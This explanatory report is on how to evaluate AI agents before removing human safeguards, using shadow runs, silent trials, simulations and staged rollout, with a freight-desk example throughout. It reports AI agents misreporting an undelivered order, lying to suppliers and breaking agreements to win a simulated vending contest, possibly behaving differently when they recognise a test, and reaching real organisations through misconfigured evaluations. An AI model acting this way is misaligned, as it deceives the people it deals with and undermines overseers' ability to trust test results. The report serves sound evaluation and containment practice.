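Even a high score on whole projects would not show that an AI system can handle the complete workflow in practice. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, are well defined and fairly self-contained. At work, part of the job is often finding out what the client wants.

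### A test for a partial product

An organisation should check whether a partial product runs the same steps, on the same cases and with the same consequences, before counting its record as evidence for the full chain.

| Partial product | Same steps? | Same cases? | Same consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose suspension | Sensor to pump, but never adds insulin | Only low glucose | Yes for too little insulin, no for too much |
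| Hybrid closed loop | All except detecting meals and dosing for them | Yes, but the user announces most meals | Yes, outside meals |
| Cooling recommendations | All except applying the setting | Yes | Yes, once a manager applies them |
| Evening warning of late shipments | Predicts a missed connection, doesn't book | Only shipments late by 6 p.m. | No, a clerk can catch errors |
| Morning freight list | Searches and checks, doesn't book | Same shipments, different carriers | No, a clerk can catch errors |

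If the answer is "no", the product's success is little evidence about that part of the full chain, and the organisation needs other evidence before it removes a safeguard there. It can still keep the product if people find it useful. Sometimes a small change to the product provides some of the missing evidence. The freight company could have the agent search for carriers that close at 5 a.m. as well as those that leave during the day, and record which one it ranks first. The agent would then be choosing among the carriers it will have to choose from at night, but a wrong choice would not cost $6,000 as long as a clerk does the booking.

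## What can running the later steps in shadow show?

The freight company's morning list leaves the booking step untested, but the company can have the agent work through bookings without making them. In shadow operation, the system receives real cases and records what it would do, while people or an older system do the actual work. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It puts no shipment or patient at risk, so it is attractive when the first useful stage is also the first dangerous one.

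### The procedure

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security methods, describes shadow operation for AI agents. The agent works on real inputs, while the software around it blocks any action that would affect outside systems or people. Reviewers then audit the trace, the record of the agent's steps and tool calls, and can reuse it as a test for later versions.

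When an agent running in shadow tries to book a truck, the software has to block the booking and then either stop the agent or return an invented confirmation. Even reading can change something. Asking a carrier for a quote may reserve space on a truck, and opening an email may mark it as read, so that the clerk overlooks it. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose running office agents in shadow beside the existing process. They also describe a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but has no permission to write to the company's systems. Restricting permissions this way is safer than instructing the agent not to act.

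The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives code for running a learned controller in shadow mode. Such a controller is a program that has learned by trial and error to run a network or a machine. The existing controller acts, and the new one logs what it would have done with the same readings. A safety model predicts the cost of both actions and records the difference. Bista puts shadow mode after tests on stored data and in simulators, and before a release to a small share of the traffic. Nobody observes what the new controller's action would have cost, so the comparison depends on how accurate the safety model is.

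*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) instead compares the system with people who decide each task without seeing the AI's decision. The procedure labels every disagreement "Human-Required", and the score, α, is the share of tasks without a disagreement. If α is below the target, the developers rework the system. Otherwise, they deploy it. Hiding the AI's decision is important because a clerk who has seen it may simply accept it, and the agreement rate would then partly measure how much the clerk trusts the AI.

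Someone has to read the disagreements, not just count them, to establish who was right, preferably without knowing which answer came from the system. If the freight agent agreed with a clerk 90% of the time on each of five steps, 40 cases a month would produce about 20 disagreements. The reviewer should also read some of the agreements, since the clerk and the agent can make the same mistake.

### The wrong input

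The main weakness of shadow operation in a long chain is that the system's actions don't affect its later inputs. In a shadow run, step 5 receives the output of step 4 as people performed it, rather than the system's own step 4 output, which it would receive if the system ran the chain alone. Engineers call this kind of test open-loop, and a test in which the system's actions do affect its later inputs closed-loop.

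Suppose the system agrees with people 90% of the time at each step, and that disagreements are independent. It then agrees with them on all of the first four steps in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. In the other 34%, it would have reached step 5 with a different carrier, price or set of papers. The shadow run tested step 5 in those cases on the input that people's decisions produced, so it doesn't show how the system would have handled the input from its own earlier steps.

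To see how much this can matter, assume that a case ends well whenever the system agrees with people at all five steps, which happens 59% of the time. Assume also that a disagreement at step 5 alone ruins the case. If *r* is the share of the other 34% that still end well, the system succeeds in

0.59 + 0.34*r*

of all cases. That is 59% if the system never recovers from leaving the people's path, and 93% if it always does or if its own path was just as good. A business with the freight desk's break-even point of 87% would need *r* to be at least 81%. The shadow run reports 90% agreement per step whatever *r* is.

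### Reset the chain or let it run on

A company can run a shadow chain either by resetting the system to match the people's work so far before every step, or by passing each of the system's outputs to its next step.

| | Reset at each step | Let the chain run on |
|---|---|---|
| Input to step 5 | The people's step 4 | The system's step 4 |
| What it measures | How well each step works on input that people produced, and which step is weakest | Whether errors carry over, whether the system repairs them, and where the whole chain ends |
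| What it can't measure | What the system does after its own mistake | How customers, carriers or patients would have responded |
| Comparison with people | At every step | Mostly at the end, because the paths separate |

Running the later steps in shadow works well as long as the steps only read. The freight agent can notice a missed connection, find a carrier and check the papers without changing anything, so the company can observe the agent's own chain up to the booking. A chain that starts by asking a customer for a missing document can't get past its first step, because in shadow the customer never receives the request. The company needs to find the first step that depends on a reply to something the system did. To go further, somebody has to invent the reply, and the shadow run becomes a simulation.

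Running both versions on the same cases is often worthwhile. If step 5 does as well on the system's own inputs as on the people's, errors at earlier steps are probably not spreading. If it does much worse on the system's inputs, the agreement rates from the reset version overstate how well the full chain performs.

The freight desk has to let the chain run on, because no staff work at night and the agent has no human path to follow. In the morning, a clerk can check whether the truck the agent chose left on time and whether the carrier could legally take the goods. The clerk can also see from the log whether the agent was ready to book before 5 a.m., but nobody can find out whether the carrier would have accepted the booking.

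### Errors that compound

A 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell shows how much a good score per step can mislead. It concerns behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If each step is worth at most one unit and the copy errs with probability ε at each step, then over *H* steps it can fall short of the expert by up to roughly the smaller of *H* and ε*H*².

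The square arises because the copy may never return to the expert's path after leaving it. At any given step, the chance that the copy leaves the path for the first time is at most ε. If it leaves at step *t* and never returns, it can lose the value of that step and all later ones, which is *H* − *t* + 1 units. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step chain loses an average of 0.1 steps if someone puts it back on track after each mistake, and about 0.53 if it never recovers. For twenty steps, the losses are 0.2 and 1.97. Doubling the length doubles the loss in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second, but a shadow run with resets would show 99% agreement in both cases.

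*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that behaviour cloning allows no better general guarantee. This is still a worst case, because an agent that discovers its chosen carrier can't take the goods may go back and look for another, and its losses then grow more slowly. The *r* in the earlier calculation is how often the agent does this, and it can be measured only by letting the agent run on its own path.

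### Estimates from old records

A company with records of how past cases ended might try to use them to estimate how the system's choices would have turned out. This is off-policy evaluation, which judges one policy (a rule for choosing actions) using records of decisions made under another. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends it, alongside silent trials, as a way to make the most of existing data before an expensive randomised trial.

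The simplest method keeps the cases in which people did what the system would have done, and gives them extra weight to stand in for the rest. Suppose clerks pick the cheaper of two carriers 80% of the time and the faster one 20% of the time, while the system would always pick the faster one. Only one record in five is usable, and it counts five times. If the chain contains three such choices, only one record in 125 matches the system throughout. At 40 cases a month, the freight company would get about one such record every three months, and its estimate would depend heavily on how that single case turned out.

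A system that behaves more like the clerks loses fewer records, but the loss still grows with each step. At 90% agreement per step, 59% of records match after five steps, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. More data can make up for the lost records, but it can't correct for information missing from them. If clerks chose the faster carrier only when a customer had phoned to complain, and nobody logged the calls, the estimate would be wrong however many records there were. If no clerk ever did what the system proposes, the records contain no outcome for it.

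### What driving tests found

Researchers on automated driving have checked open-loop scores against closed-loop ones. In an open-loop test, the system sees a recording of a person driving and plans the next few seconds. The usual score is the distance between the planned path and the path the person took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, normally in a simulator, and has to continue from wherever its own steering has put it.

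*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early evidence that distance scores are poor predictors of closed-loop driving. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between these scores and the quality of closed-loop driving, and the best open-loop entry in a competition that year drove poorly in the closed-loop part. Li and colleagues then showed that a simple network could match the best distance scores on a widely used data set using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the other cars.

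Wang and colleagues then compared published results for newer systems. For seven of them, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving, but the ranks in their table give about −0.14. Seven systems are too few to distinguish either figure from no relationship. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score (37.72), while Hydra-NeXt, which had the best score (65.89), had an error about a quarter larger than UniAD's.

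A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, matched closed-loop driving results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It checks whether the planned path would cause a collision or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Wang and colleagues explain that its caution brought penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. The 0.90 is only a rough guide because it covers just eight systems and uses figures from papers by different teams.

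NAVSIM remains open-loop, with other cars following their recorded paths whatever the system does. It improves on the distance score by scoring what would happen if the car followed the plan, instead of how closely the plan resembles a person's. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the penalty on valid alternatives and the difference between the expert's situations and the system's own among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

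Shadow running could work better for office chains than for driving, because a car makes a long series of small corrections and can drift a little with each, while the freight agent has only five steps. A Waymo result cited by Wang and colleagues may carry over more directly. Among systems with the same basic design, those with lower open-loop error had predictably fewer closed-loop failures, but this relationship did not hold between designs. If agents behave similarly, a company can use shadow scores with some confidence to compare two versions of its own agent, but should be more careful about using them to choose between two suppliers.

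### Silent trials in medicine

Many silent trials in medicine test predictions, which are easier to judge than actions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and clinicians didn't see the predictions. The researchers could check each prediction when the child went home. If a model proposes a treatment in a silent trial, the hospital sees only the result of the treatment its doctors chose.

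Silent trials can reveal serious faults even in a single prediction. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the balance between left and right among obstructed kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent data sets.

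A test on old records can easily miss practical faults. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, explains that silent (shadow) evaluation also tests whether the required inputs arrive reliably, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Similarly, a freight agent may work perfectly on stored documents but fail when a carrier's website is down.

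Clinicians don't see the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they would respond to it. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload or the time they take to report. This matters less for a system that will eventually act without anyone reading its output.

A silent trial also prevents the model's warnings from changing the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Once staff act on a model's warnings, they may prevent the events it predicted, and a successful model then appears to get worse. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found this problem in their review of 18 studies of medical AI after development.

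Hospitals don't always make good use of silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review, which found that researchers vary hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure. Some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum and omitted details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines. The trial at Great Ormond Street reported accuracy, precision, sensitivity and a score that combines the last two, all of which measure how often the predictions were right.

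El Arab and colleagues also warn against relying on overall scores. In one study they reviewed, a model still ranked patients well as its calibration deteriorated, so its predicted risks no longer matched how often the event happened. A system that acts alone above a certain risk would act on too many or too few patients, even though its AUC looked normal.

Silent trials also vary in length. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, found silent evaluations lasting from half a month to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. Two weeks may be enough to find a broken data feed, but finding a fault that appears only in flu season takes a longer trial.

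### When people are the yardstick

No later event shows directly whether an action was right, so shadow runs often judge it by whether people did the same. Utah's prescription renewals, for example, produce a record of how often physicians agree with the system. Agreement is easy to count, but using it as the standard means counting every human mistake as the correct answer.

Suppose people are right in 90% of cases. A perfect system would agree with them only 90% of the time. A system that is also right in 90% of cases, but makes its mistakes independently, would agree with them about 81% of the time, or slightly more if both sometimes make the same mistake. A system that copied people, including their mistakes, would agree 100% of the time. Ranking the three by agreement puts the copy first and the perfect system second.

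For example, in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the records of 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital and asked which antibiotics it would have prescribed in the first 24 hours, before laboratory results usually arrive. Its recommendations exactly matched the clinicians' prescriptions in 11.6% of cases and had no drug in common with them in 70%.

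The procedure in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* would label the other 88.4% of these cases "Human-Required" and almost certainly send the model back for rework. But Antonie and colleagues also checked both sets of prescriptions against rules they had written in advance for when a powerful broad-spectrum drug is justified. The clinicians broke the rules in 17.0% of cases and the model in 4.9%. A model that always agreed with the clinicians would have broken the rules just as often as they did.

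For 158 patients, a laboratory had identified the bacterium and which drugs worked against it. The model's choice would have been active in 110 of these cases, against 97 for the clinicians' choice. This is stronger evidence than agreement with clinicians, because the laboratory result didn't depend on what anyone had prescribed. But it doesn't show that patients would have done better on the model's choices. The study used old records, only some patients had a usable laboratory result, and clinicians may have had good but unrecorded reasons for choosing a broader drug. Antonie and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence of clinical superiority or patient safety.

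Other work may allow a similar independent check. For example, a clerk can look up whether a carrier is licensed for dangerous goods, regardless of which carrier the company used. Where there is no such fact to check, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using the consensus of several experts as the reference, because pathologists often disagree about the same slide.

A company can also have two people independently handle the same sample of cases and measure how often they agree. If two experienced clerks choose the same carrier only 70% of the time, an agent that agrees with them 70% of the time may be as good as either. If the clerks agree 98% of the time, the same agent probably has a problem, and the company can look for it in the cases where the agent and the clerks disagree.

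## What can a simulation of the later steps show?

In a shadow run, the freight agent cannot get past the first step that depends on a reply to its own action. A simulation supplies that reply, which makes the test closed-loop. The agent acts on an artificial copy of the people, tools or surroundings that the later steps would affect. If it books a truck and the simulated carrier refuses, it has to deal with the refusal, and the company can measure how often it recovers from its own mistakes. The accuracy of that measurement depends on how closely the simulated replies match real ones.

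### Where the replies come from

The simplest simulation is a stub, a stand-in tool that accepts any call and returns a fixed confirmation. A stub shows whether the agent calls the right tool with the right shipment number. But because it accepts every call, an agent that books with a carrier that closed an hour ago appears to have succeeded.

Recorded replies are more realistic. The company stores the answers carriers' systems gave in past cases and plays them back. This works only as long as the agent asks what the clerk asked. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in recorded conversations, where a new agent may respond differently from the original one, so the recording no longer determines the right reply at every turn.

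A language model that plays the carrier or the customer can answer any question, though it invents the answers. A test copy of real software applies the real rules, so it rejects a malformed customs number as the live system would. But nobody else is using the copy, so it can't show what happens when another customer takes the last space on the truck.

Physical simulators use equations to calculate how a car, a building or a body responds. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains in its section on testing that insulin delivery needs a simulator because ordinary software tests check the parts of a program and the connections between them, but not how the program and the patient's metabolism affect each other.

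The freight company would need a different copy for each step:

| Step | What to use | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the missed connection | Recorded tracking data, since nothing the agent does changes them | New faults in the data feed |
| Find another carrier | Recorded offers, and a language model to answer questions | Whether anyone replies at 3 a.m. |
| Check the price and the papers | Recorded documents and a test copy of the licence register | Kinds of error that the records don't contain |
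| Book | A test copy of the booking system that can also refuse, stall and answer late | Whether the carrier would have kept to the booking |
| Tell the customer | A language model playing the customer | How real customers react |

None of these steps needs a physical simulator, because the agent handles only information. The company would need one to estimate whether the new truck arrives on time.

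The booking step deserves the most work. If the carrier's system accepts an order but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will book a second truck. With a stub, the confirmation never gets lost, and if it gets lost in one real case out of 200, the company would wait an average of five months to see it. In a simulation, the company can lose the confirmation in every tenth case and find out within a day what the agent does.

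### The simulator that replaced animal trials

The early products on the insulin roadmap were useful on their own, but each new control algorithm still needed testing before it could dose a person. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of such algorithms.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes the simulator's parts. One is a set of simulated people whose metabolism varies as it does among real people with type 1 diabetes. Another reproduces the errors of three glucose sensors then in use, and a third reproduces how two insulin pumps deliver their doses. When a simulated person eats, equations for the stomach and gut determine how glucose enters the blood. The sensor model adds its error to the glucose level, the algorithm under test uses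 the result to choose a dose, and the pump model delivers it. The insulin changes the person's glucose, which affects the algorithm's next reading.

The simulated population has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew each person's characteristics from distributions that describe the real population, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day for one person takes under two seconds. One computer can therefore test an algorithm on all 300 people for a simulated day within ten minutes.

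The developers validated the simulator against measurements from people. Dalla Man and Cobelli report that it adequately reproduced the glucose swings researchers had observed when people with type 1 diabetes ate a test meal.

*Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) describes a clinical trial of a controller designed entirely on the 300 simulated people. The trial, run in adults in 2008 and 2009, compared the controller with the best treatment without automatic control. Under automatic control, night-time episodes of low glucose fell from 23 to 5, and the overnight time in the target range rose from 64% to 78%, according to the summary of results. This is good evidence for the controller but weaker evidence for the simulator, because a controller can work well in people even if the model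 behind it is wrong in places.

The FDA's acceptance covered preclinical testing, which comes before anyone tries a device on people. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) gives guidelines for simulated tests that could support an application for an investigational device exemption, which is permission to study an unapproved device in patients. A good simulated result could therefore help a developer start a human trial, but couldn't replace it. *Diabetes Technology* states that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. It describes the simulator as a way to test extreme situations and the algorithm's stability, and to rule out designs that don't work.

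Within those limits, the simulator was very successful. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody ran animal experiments to design these algorithms after 2008. Simulation also allows tests that would be unethical in people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes another simulator, from Cambridge, on which researchers can simulate lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the user didn't announce.

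But the accepted version had faults. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that it underestimated hypoglycaemia. This was dangerous because an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin would have looked safer than it was. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the version submitted to the FDA in 2013, which improved the equations for low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

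Both versions also produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, whereas a real person's response differs between the two. A 2017 version corrected this, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. The simulator still left out exercise when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used a different one that included it.

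Researchers found and corrected these errors because they could compare the simulated glucose with real measurements. They could also use the same equations for every new algorithm, since a body responds to insulin the same way whichever program chose the dose. The freight company has no such equations for carriers and customers, who respond to what the agent writes.

### A simulated shop and a real one

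Two experiments with AI agents come close to a direct comparison of simulated and real work. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Another language model answers its emails to wholesalers, using real information about each wholesaler from the web. A formula simulates the customers. It gives each product a normal price and a usual number of sales, lowers sales as the price rises, and adjusts them for the weekday, season, weather and choice of products.

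Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844.05. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, and failed to restock the machine. It then declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account was still charged the daily fee.

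Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

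Vending-Bench calculated demand with a formula and had no customers who could ask for a discount, so it could not have shown how easily customers would talk the agent into one. The comparison with the real shop is imperfect because the model, the tools and the number of runs also differed. The real shop was also partly simulated. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its email tool couldn't send real emails. The main change from simulated to real was in the customers, who were also the main source of trouble.

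| | Vending-Bench (2025) | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several; Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees | Anthropic employees, later also journalists |
| Purchases | A language model plays the wholesalers | Andon Labs staff play the wholesalers | A person checks each purchase |
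| Stocking shelves | A second AI agent, in simulation | People | People |
| Result | $2,217.93 on average, from $500 | A loss | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the second phase, which had newer models, better tools and more machines. One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent must look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acting as its manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

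People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids. Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, who were Anthropic employees and, the company notes, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

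Vending-Bench 2 incorporates lessons from real deployments. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. In early 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000, about an eighth of that estimate.

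That summer, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It won partly by breaking 11 agreements with its rivals and lying to suppliers, according to the trade article *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

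A freight company that counted only successful bookings could give more autonomy to an agent that lies to carriers. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the related point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Someone therefore has to read the agent's messages as well as check its final balance.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

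Replacing the formula with a language model gives the agent a customer who can talk but may not behave like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. They used the same agent and 165 tasks throughout, and had one of 31 language models or one of 451 people play the customer.

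The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It appeared to perform better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. These models gave the agent more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

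Better instructions didn't solve the problem. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but overall it resembled people less. The agent's success rate with the model also became a worse guide to its success rate with people.

Simulation doesn't always overstate the agent's success. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. It defined the levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from none to all five. This selection fixed the simulated average at 50%, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States.

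The gap is small because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the first difference, since an agent that really succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance.

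The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were a worse guide to the second group. If the freight company's customers write in hurried or broken English, tests with simulated customers who write perfect English may miss many of the agent's mistakes.

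Changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of that size could determine whether the freight desk makes money. An agent that books correctly in 90% of simulated cases appears to earn $210 a case, but if its true success rate is 81%, it loses about $410 a case.

A company could check its simulated customers before relying on them, but the available checks miss many faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. Three published sets of checks caught only five or six of the ten. They even gave users told to accept broken work higher combined scores than normal users. A new set of checks from the same team caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

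Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people as the customers. The freight company could do this with two clerks, who would spend an afternoon playing carriers and customers in 30 cases that the agent has already handled in simulation. If the agent does much worse with the clerks, the company shouldn't base any decisions on the simulated score.

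### An agent that recognises the test

A simulation can also mislead if the agent recognises it as a simulation. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may break a promise that it would keep with a real supplier, so it is hard to know what Claude Opus 5's broken agreements predict. The agent may also be more careful than usual if it thinks it is in a safety test, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to remove a safeguard.

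Suppose the freight agent recognises half of the simulated cases as simulations and makes no wrong bookings in them, but gets 15% wrong in the cases it believes are real. Its measured error rate is 7.5%, and it appears to earn about $380 a case. At night, with real shipments, it gets 15% wrong and loses $135 a case. Running more simulated cases would make the company more confident in the 7.5% figure without correcting it.

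Small inconsistencies can reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation. In Project Vend, the agent discovered that it was communicating over Slack, not by email as its instructions said. Similar clues include simulated carriers that answer within a second at 3 a.m. and customers who are all called John Smith.

How often an agent recognises a test depends on the model and the test, so a rate measured on somebody else's simulation is of little use to the freight company. The company can look for mentions of a test in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent may notice without mentioning it. A better check is to give the agent a mix of real past cases and simulated ones and ask it which are which. If it does no better than guessing, the simulation is probably convincing enough. If it does better, the company still won't know whether the agent behaves differently in the simulation.

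The company can test for that at the steps where the agent only reads, because it already has shadow records of how the agent finds carriers and checks papers in real cases. If the agent checks the papers twice in simulation but only once in the shadow run, either it has detected the simulation or the simulated papers look more suspicious than real ones. The company needs to fix either fault before it can learn much from the simulated bookings.

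### Checking that nothing gets out

A simulation protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach them. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had affected real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A simulation that fails to contain the agent can be more dangerous than an ordinary deployment, because the people running it expect no real consequences and may not watch for them. The agent may also be less careful if its instructions describe everything it encounters as artificial.

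The freight company therefore has to test the isolation before the run. After warning the carrier, an engineer tries from inside the simulation to email an outside address that the company owns, open an outside web page and make a small booking on the live system. All three attempts have to fail. The engineer also removes every live password and access key, so that a tool connected to the wrong system by mistake still can't log in. The company has to repeat these checks whenever the agent's tools change, because a new tool may provide another way to reach outside systems.

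Making a simulation more realistic can also make it more harmful if the agent's messages get out. Vending-Bench makes its task more realistic by using the names and email addresses of real wholesalers. If someone had connected the agent's email tool to the internet, its orders and its messages to the FBI could have reached real people. The freight company could give its simulated carriers ordinary names but email addresses on a domain it owns, so that any email that leaves the simulation goes to the company.

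## Can the full chain be run on a few safe cases first?

Simulated carriers respond only in ways that somebody built into them. The freight company can find out how real carriers respond by letting the agent make real bookings for a few shipments. In this approach, called staging by case, the system runs every step without a person, including the final act, but only for cases that meet a stated rule. Each promotion widens the rule. Each of these cases delivers its full value from the first night because the system completes the whole chain.

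### Choosing the first cases

An organisation can limit cases in at least six ways, which protect against different problems:

| Limit | At the freight desk | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Domestic loads only | Misread customs papers |
| Place | One route | Unfamiliar carriers |
| Hours | Only nights before a working day | Mistakes that nobody finds until Monday |
| Money at stake | Loads worth under $20,000 | A single very expensive mistake |
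| Reversibility | Only carriers that allow free cancellation until 9 a.m. | Mistakes that a clerk finds at 8 but can't undo |
| Number per day | Two bookings a night | The same mistake on every load |

The cap on numbers matters most when failures are not independent. Suppose a storm makes ten shipments miss their connections and the agent misreads the same carrier's licence each time. Without the cap, it would make ten wrong bookings before anyone arrives, instead of two.

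So far, every right booking has saved $900 and every wrong one has cost $6,000. Suppose these are averages, and that mistakes with cheap domestic loads cost much less than mistakes with international ones. The company could then widen the agent's work in four stages:

| Stage | Loads added per month | Right booking saves | Wrong booking costs | Break-even for these loads | Most the desk can save per month | Most it can lose per month |
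|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 domestic, under $20,000, one route | $600 | $1,500 | 71% | $3,600 | $9,000 |
| 2 | 10 domestic, under $20,000, other routes | $600 | $1,500 | 71% | $9,600 | $24,000 |
| 3 | 10 domestic, $20,000 or more | $960 | $4,800 | 83% | $19,200 | $72,000 |
| 4 | 14 international | $1,200 | $12,000 | 91% | $36,000 | $240,000 |

The first stage provides a tenth of the full saving with less than 4% of the full risk. The company can also stop partway and still benefit. For example, an agent that is right 85% of the time on every kind of load would earn about $5,500 a month on the 26 domestic loads, but would lose $5,400 a month if it handled all 40.

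### The operational design domain

Driverless vehicles are the best documented example of staging by case. Each system may drive itself only in stated conditions, which developers call its operational design domain. A draft definition from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2016) included road type and speed range. The California DMV (2025) later proposed requiring manufacturers to state the domain when they apply for a permit and certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside it. The rules it adopted also require 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain before a company can deploy driverless cars. Utah limits its prescription system more simply, with a list of permitted drugs.

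Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi market, chose this approach over selling driver assistance first. Its early application to test cars in California with nobody at the wheel limited them to a defined area where it had already tested extensively. Until November 2025, its permitted area in the state was still mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

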